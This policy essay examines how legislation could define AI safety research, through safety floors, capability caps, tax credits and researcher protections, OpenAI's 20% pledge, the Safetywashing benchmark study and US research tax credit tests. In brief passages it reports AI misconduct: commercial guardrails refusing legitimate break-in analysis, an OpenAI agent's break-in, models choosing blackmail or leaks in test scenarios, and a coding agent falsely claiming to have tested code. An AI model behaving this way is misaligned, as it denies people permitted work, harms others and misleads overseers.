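# How a law could define qualifying AI safety research

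## Why a law would need to define AI safety research

AI safety research is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things faster or more cheaply. The companies that build the most advanced models (frontier developers) do both, often with the same people and chips, and have little need to separate them exactly in their daily work. But a law has to separate them if it treats them differently. If a company must do a minimum amount of safety research, or gets money or an exemption for doing it, somebody has to decide which projects count.

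Some projects are easy to classify as safety or capability research, but others serve both purposes. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI planned to deliberately train models to misbehave and then check whether its detection methods caught them, which is safety research on almost any definition. An engineer who finds a way to train an equally good model on half as many chips is doing capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. OpenAI counted this among its current techniques for aligning AI, that is, for getting a model to do what people intend. It also played a large part in turning raw text predictors into chatbots that people pay for.

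Mixed work makes relabelling easy, which means reporting work under a favoured legal category without changing the work. A developer that has trained its models on human feedback for years could start reporting all of that training as safety research when a safety-spending law takes effect. It would comply with the law without making its models any safer, and if the wording were loose enough, it could do so without lying.

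### Four legal uses, and what a mistake costs in each

The most direct use of a definition is to set a safety floor, a legal minimum share of a developer's money, staff or compute that must go to safety research. (Compute is the processing capacity used to train, test and run models, usually counted in chip-hours.) Suppose the floor is 25% of research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's own estimate for a single week. A developer at 6% would have to add 19 percentage points. It could start new safety projects, which would mean giving up some capability research or customers, or it could do some paperwork to reclassify projects it already runs. If two-fifths of the work it reports as safety research is really capability research, a developer that reports 25% is spending only 15% of its research compute on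 safety.

A law that required companies to use at least a quarter of their compute for "safety" in general would let them count monitoring as well as research. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring models for bad behaviour may well prevent harm, but most of it is routine operation rather than research. If it added 20% to every workload, it would take up a sixth of a company's total compute. The company would then be two-thirds of the way to the legal minimum before it did any research.

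A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill according to how much it spends on work that meets the legal definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed one for AI safety. If the definition is too loose, the treasury pays companies for things they would have done anyway. This wastes money but doesn't reduce the amount of safety research, and a legislature can limit the loss by limiting the credit. If the definition is too narrow, some good projects miss the subsidy, though companies may still fund them. A mistake in the definition would probably do less harm here than in the other three uses.

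Mistakes in the definition matter much more under a cap on capability research than under a floor on safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a 15% cap on capability research, with safety research outside it. The paper gives the example of a company that starts with 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on other research. To comply, that company would have to give up most of its research programme, so it would have a very strong incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. Every chip-hour it relabelled would go to the activity the cap is meant to limit. If the definition were too narrow, real safety projects would count against the cap and compete with capability projects for a much smaller allowance. If one law combined a floor with a cap, each relabelled chip-hour would both help fill the floor and free room under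 the cap.

When a law protects researchers, defining the research too narrowly is a worse error than defining it too broadly. Such a law might protect people who test AI systems for dangerous flaws from being prosecuted, sued or denied access to the models. A researcher whose work falls just outside the definition isn't protected, and may reasonably decide to study something else. Too broad a definition could protect an intruder who calls himself a researcher, but a drafter can prevent much of that by adding a separate condition, such as permission from the system's owner.

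The same gap exists in computer security, a neighbouring field. The August 2026 survey *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research in any of the ten state measures it covered, four of them enacted. Federal protection is also limited. Justice Department policy directs prosecutors to decline computer-crime cases against good-faith researchers, but expressly gives those researchers no right they could enforce in court. The survey also describes an indirect problem, which it labels an inference: a developer with a legal duty to mitigate "cyberattack" risk has one more reason to refuse anything that looks like hacking. Such refusals already happen without any such duty. When staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a break-in by an OpenAI agent in July 2026, the guardrails on commercial models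 blocked their first attempts at analysis, so they used an openly available model on their own machines.

So a drafter has reason to define safety research narrowly for a floor or a cap and more broadly for a protection. Copying a definition from a floor or cap into a protection would be a mistake, even if it had worked well in the original law.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

One frontier developer has already set itself something like a safety floor, and the dispute over whether it kept that commitment has largely been about how the commitment was worded.

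On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

The base (the total against which a share is measured) was therefore the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, excluding anything it acquired later. The compute was meant for a problem rather than a single team, since OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, including in scaling methods up to deployment. The text defined the subject matter more narrowly than people later remembered, describing the new team's work as additional to existing efforts on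 the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation. It gave no schedule within the four years.

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received close to 20%. They said its compute came from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the article. But their account fits what Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that September,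 which was that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which matters more to a drafter than the shortfall does. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These readings differ widely, and if the company grows fast enough, all of them can end up as a small share of its capacity. If a hypothetical company had 100 units of capacity in the first year and doubled it every year, it would have 800 in the fourth. A pledge of 20 units a year would then be 2.5% of its capacity, and a pledge of five units a year would be about 0.6%.

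Later descriptions of the commitment were broader. In July 2024 five U.S. senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. Their description left out the fixed 2023 base, the four-year period and the focus on superintelligence. OpenAI replied that it stood by its promise, and NDTV (2024) quoted a post in which Altman described it as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company".

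| Version | Share of what | For what | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Four years |
| Kahn, May 2024 | Computing resources available in July 2023 | The Superalignment team | Four years, schedule unclear |
| Letter from members of the U.S. Senate, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
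| Altman's post in NDTV, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends on what it promised. If it promised compute to the Superalignment team, the evidence that it broke the pledge is fairly strong. If it promised compute for superintelligence alignment across the company, an outsider would need figures for every team's compute and a rule for sorting them, and the four-year period does not end until July 2027. If the promise covered "safety efforts" in general, filters and monitoring for ChatGPT might count, and OpenAI could have kept it without giving the Superalignment team any compute. A law with the same gaps would leave a regulator with the same uncertainty, and the developer's lawyers would choose the interpretation.

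### Who has asked for a minimum share

The best-known call for a minimum commitment to AI safety is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. It asks major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It lists research problems that include making models honest and easier to oversee, making them behave reliably in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings and testing them for dangerous abilities. That is enough detail for an appeal to scientists and governments, but as a legal test it would admit too much, because "ethical use" has no clear limits and every product team already works on reliability.

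Most of the 2026 proposals count compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes a 25% floor for safety research that companies carry out transparently. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for the same share to go to safety once models score 205 on a capability index (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169). The figure comes from nuclear power, where, according to the post, safety makes up at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. That money pays for safety protocols and procedures at a working plant, so the analogy would support counting safeguards and monitoring rather than requiring a quarter of compute for research.

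Larsen and Dean's cap requires a definition of capability research instead, and safety research falls into the remainder, "non-capabilities R&D". The full version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a supplement on where to draw that line. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, does not specify a share in its August 2026 outline of how to "pace" AI development. Under its outline, the government would set danger thresholds for automated AI research and encourage any company that crosses one to move resources into either spreading existing AI more widely or research that makes further automation safer. That research includes work to make society more resilient to AI as well as work to make the models themselves safer. Work on defences against engineered viruses could therefore count, although it would not meet a definition limited to the behaviour of AI systems.

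The total against which a law measures a required percentage can matter as much as the percentage itself. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research and other research together take 68% of the company's compute, and the rest goes mainly to serving customers. A 25% floor for safety research would require 25% of the company's total compute if measured against all compute, but only 17% if measured against research compute alone. The 4% of total compute that the company already uses for safety research is about 6% of its research compute.

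Formal modelling also gives some indication of what a floor could achieve. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%; where the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. These numbers depend on the calibration and assume that safety compute produces knowledge that lowers later risk, which relabelled compute would not do. Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. Much of the mixed work that a loose definition would let in falls under that exception.

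Even a law with no floor or cap might need to define the categories. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Auditors cannot verify the figure for safety research without a rule for what counts as safety research.

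### What US law defines in late 2026

Four states have enacted laws on frontier AI. California's has applied since January 2026 and Connecticut's frontier provisions since October. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the four appears to define safety research or set a minimum share of it.

AI safety bills and frameworks define the danger and who must guard against it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that runs to June 2026, covers six state bills and three other frameworks, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It found four duties in all nine: to adopt a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. A developer may need research to do these things well, but its duty is to produce the document and take the precautions. The state bills mostly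 determine which models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, along with cost or revenue thresholds. They define catastrophic risk by the number of people killed or seriously injured and the amount of damage. In the enacted laws of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

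One of these laws, New York's, exempts accredited colleges and universities from developers' duties when they do academic AI research. The exemption depends on who does the research and in what setting, so it would cover a university team making models more capable but not an independent safety researcher.

Congress has not enacted a counterpart. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 contains voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The most developed federal text is the Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft when *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) analysed it in July. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. Its single definition of "development" includes both safety tests and capability training. It covers what a developer does with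 a model before release: setting training objectives, training, changing the weights, and evaluating whether the model meets "safety or capability thresholds".

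## Choosing which kinds of research count as safety

Once a drafter knows what a definition is for, they must choose which research it covers. There is no official list to copy. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, wanted to count AI safety papers, it found no widely accepted standard for which ones to include. It wrote its own, published as *How we define AI safety*. Other groups use quite different definitions. Most of the differences come from disputes over whether safety means preventing catastrophes or preventing any harm, and whether anyone can separate making a model behave well from making it more useful.

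### Eight candidate fields

Few people would leave alignment research out of the definition altogether, because a very capable model with the wrong goals could do enormous damage without anyone misusing it. But a model that does what its users want is also a better product, so developers could probably relabel commercial work as safety research more easily in this field than in any other.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its answers. Their work might reveal aims that a model had learned to hide in its answers. But much of it is basic science, which makes it hard for a drafter to classify. A paper on how a small model adds two numbers may help somebody detect deception ten years from now, or it may never help with that at all.

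Robustness means that a model keeps working on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs designed to fool it. Failures can kill people, as when a self-driving car misreads a road sign. But every product team wants fewer errors, so counting all robustness work would include a lot of ordinary quality improvement. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted conference papers by a narrower rule, counting attacks on language models and AI agents as safety and the robustness of narrow image classifiers as reliability.

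Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do things like help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. Developers and regulators need the results to decide what precautions to take. But the tests don't by themselves make a model safer, and state laws already require developers to assess catastrophic risks, so a safety floor might give credit for work the developer had to do anyway. Engineers can also use a good test of hacking skill to train models to hack better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a cycle in which people introduce new capability benchmarks (standard tests), improve on them, game them and eventually reach the top score.

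Misuse safeguards stop people from using a model to do harm. Researchers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter hazardous material out of the training data, or try to remove knowledge a model has already learned. These safeguards are among the best candidates for a floor because they usually restrict the product rather than improve it. The drafter will have difficulty separating research on new safeguards from the running of existing ones.

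Protecting model weights from theft can contribute to safety, because a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that users can do this relatively easily with openly released models. But the weights are a developer's most valuable asset, so it would guard them without any safety law, and most of the money goes on ordinary security staff and equipment. A drafter could count only the development of new protective methods.

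Fairness research looks for and reduces discrimination by AI systems, and privacy research protects the people whose data they use. Both address current harms, but they overlap with duties under discrimination and data-protection law, so a developer could meet a safety research floor with compliance work. Researchers who count safety papers classify the two fields inconsistently. ETO includes undesired bias but excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning. Silva classes privacy-preserving methods as ethics but attacks that extract training data from a language model as safety, so showing that a model leaks medical records would count as safety research but training a model so that it can't leak them would not.

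### Catastrophic risk or any harm

The disagreement over fairness and privacy follows a split among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations joined authors from the same camp, either "safety" or "ethics". According to the paper, people in the ethics camp say that a focus on unlikely extinction scenarios diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Their critics answer that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

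Silva takes the ethics side, arguing that no account of AI safety is adequate if it ignores harm to Black people. Silva defined safety narrowly, much as frontier developers' own frameworks do, and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the definition explains some of this result, since most work on social bias falls into the ethics category under it. But in a check that did not depend on the categories, only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Most developers' frameworks also set no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it.

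In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. They define safety research as whatever prevents or mitigates harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and they think people should judge each effort on its merits.

People who prioritize catastrophic risks usually point to the scale of the harm. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton said the same year that the prospect of AI replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

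A drafter setting a floor for safety research can ask which research developers would neglect without one, rather than which harms matter more. That gives some reason to leave out fairness and privacy, because other laws already push developers to address them. The same reason doesn't apply to a law that protects researchers, because someone who shows that a hiring model discriminates may need protection as much as someone who shows that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent.

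A narrow definition doesn't guarantee research on catastrophes either. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, 72% were on interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling untrustworthy models. The true share may be higher, because conference papers leave out much of what companies do internally. Still, a legislature that wants work on catastrophic risk would have to specify it in the law, and could borrow the thresholds for deaths and damage that state laws already use.

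Governments have also changed what they mean by "safety". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Britain and the United States had just declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and data poisoning, but they disagreed about safety. Some took it to mean that a system works reliably, while others included harms such as deepfakes and biased decisions. One thought Britain was continuing some of its safety work, such as preventing AI-generated images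 of child sexual abuse, under the new name.

Neither country needed to amend a statute to do this. If a 2024 law had given a tax credit for "research in areas designated by the AI Safety Institute", bias research could have lost the credit within a year without a vote in the legislature. Lawmakers who care which harms the research addresses should name those harms in the law.

### Learning from human feedback

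The argument over whether alignment and capability can be separated has mostly been about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made chatbots better behaved and more useful. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano thought researchers would struggle with harder alignment problems until somebody had put a basic solution into practice. More ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge work they can't check alone, share many components with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF also gives researchers realistic failures to study, such as a model that learns to mislead the people who rate it.

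He accepted that RLHF made models more useful and profitable, but thought that this had sped up AI progress very little. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have eventually turned to RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was about the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capability research. Christiano gave more weight to the fact that ChatGPT was easy to use, that OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

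The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference was modest. Another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. But OpenAI may have also changed the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka later cited "Sydney", Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, though he was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

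The two disagreed less about the numbers than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that, and guessed that such an increase might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. Habryka thought this money would speed up progress several times more than average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building human-level AI.

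Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capability if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a lot, and that showing a harmful side effect doesn't show that it outweighs the benefit. I think his logic is right, but it doesn't help a regulator much.

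Even two well-informed people who agreed that there was some capability spillover could only guess at its size, and their guesses depended on what other companies would have done otherwise, which no auditor could check.

Christiano's post contains a narrower category that a drafter might use. He wanted each project to address an important failure, and did not think that improving RLHF automatically counted as alignment research. His examples included getting correct answers where human judges can't easily check them, and fixing cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers to users. A definition like this would cover research on known failures of human feedback but exclude routine use of feedback to refine a product.

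Interpretability raises the same problem with even less evidence. If one team works out how a model does arithmetic, another team could use that finding to make models better at arithmetic. Silva's rules count any interpretability work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if it studies a toy model, so commercially valuable discoveries would qualify along with harmless ones. A drafter could require a link to a safety task, such as detecting deception, but this would exclude some of the basic science that deception detectors may depend on.

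### The "Safetywashing" study

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. In *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress, they asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable models.

The researchers collected the results of 27 base models, which only predict text, and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted combination of the 12 results that best captured the differences between models. A model's capability score is its total on that combination. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results among chat models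 and 78% among base models.

The team then ranked the models by capability score and by score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and a figure near zero means they are largely unrelated. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team called any correlation below 40% low.

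| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 78.7%; 62.1% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard questions used in research on overseeing AI | GPQA; QuALITY | 77.7%; 88.8% |
| Coping with older kinds of misleading text | ANLI; AdvGLUE; AdvGLUE++ | 81.5%; 65.5%; 45.8% |
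| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ (ambiguous questions) | 33.2%; 28.5%; −37.3% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

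Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The results were broadly similar when training compute was used instead of the capability score, based on the 21 chat models with usable compute figures.

The result sometimes depended on the choice of formula. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, while a stronger model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a common measure called the Brier score, on which lower is better, adds a term equal to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of correct answers. The weaker model therefore scores 0.21 and the stronger one about 0.05, so the stronger model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy,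 compared with 20.1% for a measure without the extra term.

Ren and colleagues also wrote out the usual arguments for and against working on most of these fields, and found that the arguments predicted the results poorly. Based on the data, they defined AI safety as "clearly delineated research goals that are empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". Work on jailbreaks, sycophancy and weapons knowledge would still count under that definition, but much work on human preferences and truthfulness would not, at least as measured by the benchmarks of the time. The researchers also noticed that people tend to treat anything a safety team publishes as safety research, and a law that counted the output of a developer's "safety team" would turn that habit into a legal rule.

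These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and they cover benchmarks rather than research projects. GPQA, for example, is a set of hard science questions that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI. More capable models answer more of them correctly, but that is little evidence of whether a method for supervising those models works. The scoring nearly guarantees the weapons result, since a model with no knowledge gets the best safety score. The study could not answer the question about interpretability because it left out fields without well-established benchmarks.

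Later work makes it harder to sort whole fields in this way. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general-knowledge test. For the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, the correlation was only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 when just nine models had been tested. So the same benchmark can look like a capability test or a separate safety test, depending on the scoring rule and the models in the sample.

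*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those sharing a capability label generally ranked models similarly. Benchmarks labelled "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often did not agree with others under the same label. They may still be well made, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things, but this makes it awkward to use the word in a law as if it had a single meaning.

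The negative correlations have held up better. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were, if anything, more likely to choose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or misbehave more on their own. A drafter therefore shouldn't assume that capability research will produce safety as a by-product.

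### How the boundary changes the size of the field

Research agendas tend to define safety research broadly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covered technical work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and excluded policy research. The word "merely" leaves room for work that does both. The agenda's three parts were assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. Its glossary defined terms only for use in the paper and did not claim that its definitions were better than the alternatives. That approach is sensible for a research agenda but would be no use in a statute.

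The 2026 edition made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth part. Its priorities now range from biological weapons to child safety, mental health and the reliability of AI agents in business. It describes reliability and security concerns as leading obstacles to the adoption of agents, and states that progress on them helps innovation as much as safety. A developer could fairly cite that passage to count a good deal of product engineering as safety research. The agenda also favours building AI tools for cyber defence, whereas ETO's definition excludes research that uses AI to detect intrusions, because the danger doesn't come from the AI system.

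Counts of published papers show how much these choices matter.

| Count | Papers examined | What counts | Qualifying papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Broad, including bias and robustness | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Same | Safety, ethics and mixed | 6,442 | 6.3% |
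| Silva | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Frontier safety only | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Silva | Same | Frontier safety and ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier safety only | 2,328 | 4.2% |

When the set of papers stays the same, including ethics more than doubles the size of the field in Roytburg and Miller's count and nearly triples it in Silva's. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, ETO uses a very broad definition but finds the smallest share. It compares safety papers with all AI research rather than with papers at a few leading conferences. The percentage depends on the base as well as the definition, as it does with a safety floor.

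Including or excluding a single field can also change how much research counts as safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, found that safety's share of papers at three leading conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest field, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Leaving it out would cut the overall share from 4.2% to 3.0%. Leaving out research on controlling untrustworthy models would hardly change the share, because there were only nine such papers.

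Even a detailed written definition leaves room for judgement. Silva used one AI model to sort the papers and a second to check a sample. Their labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of the paper's main goals or only a side note. After a standard correction for chance, agreement on the second question was only moderate. A regulator would face that harder question with every piece of work with mixed goals, and would often have to rely on a description written by the company that wanted the credit.

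## Testing purpose and method, as research tax credits do

US tax officials have been judging companies' descriptions of their own research since 1981, when Congress created a tax credit for businesses that increase their research spending. Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Credit for increasing research activities*, defines "qualified research" by both purpose (why a company did the work) and method (how it did the work). A project can fail completely and still qualify. An AI safety law could borrow a good deal from section 41, but Congress wrote the definition to separate research from routine business, so it would not exclude most capability research.

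### One AI project and four tests

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The agent sometimes reports that it has tested its code when it hasn't. A team wants to build a detector that reads the model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the agent is about to make a false report. The project has to pass four tests to earn the credit.

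The section 174 test is named after a provision on deducting research costs, although the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, refers to section 174A. The company must be trying to remove uncertainty about how to develop or improve a product. Under the regulations, it faces uncertainty if the information available to it doesn't establish whether it can make the improvement, how to make it, or what design to use. The detector project passes this test because the team doesn't know whether the model's internal activity differs before a false report.

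The technological information test requires the work to rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. The detector relies on computer science. The people building it don't need particular degrees, though their qualifications can be evidence.

Under the business component test, the company must intend the results to be useful for a new or improved product, process, piece of software or technique that it sells or uses in its business. The detector passes easily because it will go into the coding agent. A study of how a small model adds two numbers might not pass unless the company could name something it hoped to improve. The test is a poor fit for a safety law because research with the clearest commercial use qualifies most easily. Section 41 has a separate credit for basic research without "a specific commercial objective", but it covers only cash that a company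 pays to universities and similar organisations under a written agreement.

The process of experimentation test is about method. Substantially all of the research activities (at least 80%, under the regulations) must be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality. The team would pass if it compared a classifier that reads the model's internal activity with a second model that reads the agent's logs, tried both on recorded sessions, found that the classifier misses false reports late in long sessions, and revised it. It would fail if it only compared several commercial monitoring tools and bought the best one, because the regulations don't treat choosing among vendors' products as experimentation.

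### What section 41 leaves out

Research that passes all four tests still does not qualify for the credit if it falls into one of eight excluded categories, which KPMG, an accounting firm, lists in a 2026 guide to audits of the credit. Some of these exclusions would suit a safety law. Section 41 excludes "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control". Under a similar rule, a developer could not count running the same biological-weapons evaluation on every new release, but could count designing a better one. The rule would also help separate research on new safeguards from the operation of existing ones. Section 41 also excludes adapting an existing product to one customer's needs, such as adjusting a content filter to a bank's house rules, and copying an existing product from public information.

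Other exclusions would remove work that a safety law should cover. Section 41 excludes the social sciences, so it would leave out experiments on whether people notice when a chatbot misleads them, or how often human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. It also excludes research done outside the United States. That makes sense for a subsidy meant to help the American economy, but a safety finding from a developer's London office is as useful as one from San Francisco.

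Section 41 also excludes research after commercial production begins. Read literally, this would rule out a lot of safety research, because some failures appear only when millions of people use a model. But in its 2004 regulations, the tax authority interpreted the exclusions for production, adaptation and duplication as not covering research that otherwise meets the tests. A drafter who copied the statute without the regulations would get a much stricter rule.

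A company can't claim the credit for research to the extent that somebody else funds it. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, a company that keeps no substantial rights in the results is ineligible, while payments that depend on the research succeeding don't count as funding. In June 2026 the Tax Court largely denied an architecture partnership's claim because of this exclusion. KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) places the decision among recent cases that make it hard for professional firms to show that their clients didn't fund the work. An outside evaluator that tests a developer's model for a fixed fee, payable whatever it finds, would probably have the same trouble claiming the credit. The developer could usually count 65% of the fee if the testing was qualified research. A safety floor needs a similar rule, or two companies could both count the same project.

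Software that a company builds mainly for its own use must pass a stricter test on top of the usual four. Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs Address Research Credit for Internal Use Software* lists the three conditions Congress intended: the software must be innovative, its development must involve significant economic risk, and the company must not be able to buy it commercially. Software for use in qualified research or in certain production processes is exempt from the stricter test (Federal Register, 2016). A tool that researchers build to run qualifying experiments therefore avoids it, but a system that only monitors the developer's own agents during office work might have to pass it. A law with a stricter test for unsold software would make it harder for many safety tools to qualify, because they have no paying customers.

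### The discovery test of 2001

Congress tightened the definition in 1986 because companies had been claiming the credit for almost any spending on new products. At hearings in 1984, lawmakers and Treasury officials had cited claims by fast-food restaurants, fashion designers and hair stylists. The new text required companies to do the research "for the purpose of discovering information" that was technological in nature. It didn't specify whether the information had to be new to everybody or only to the company.

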